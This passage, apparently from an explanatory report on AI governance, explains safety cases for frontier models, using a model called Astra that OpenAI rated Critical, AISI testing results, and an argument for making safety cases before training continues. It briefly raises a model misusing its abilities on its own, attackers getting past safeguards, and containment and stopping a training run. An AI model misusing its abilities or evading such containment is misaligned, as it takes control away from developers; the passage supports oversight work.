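Test scores alone can't establish whether a model is safe enough. Safety-critical industries have long brought the evidence together in a safety case, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Whoever writes one has to state the claim and connect each piece of evidence to it, which gives critics a specific argument to challenge. For example, a safety case for Astra that cited its perfect record on the planted target would have to explain why AISI's result didn't undermine the same claim.

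The simplest safety case is that a model can't do the harm in question. In 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking. OpenAI can no longer make it for Astra, because it rated the model Critical. It has to argue instead that attackers can't get past the safeguards and that the model won't misuse its abilities on its own. Both claims are harder to establish by testing, because they depend on what attackers will come up with and what the model will do in situations the tests didn't cover.

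In September 2026 OpenAI argued for making a safety case before training continues, as well as before release. This follows from its own rules for Critical models. Testing the latest saved copy of a model doesn't reveal what further training will add, so the case for continuing has to rest mainly on containment and on the developer's ability to notice trouble and stop the run.
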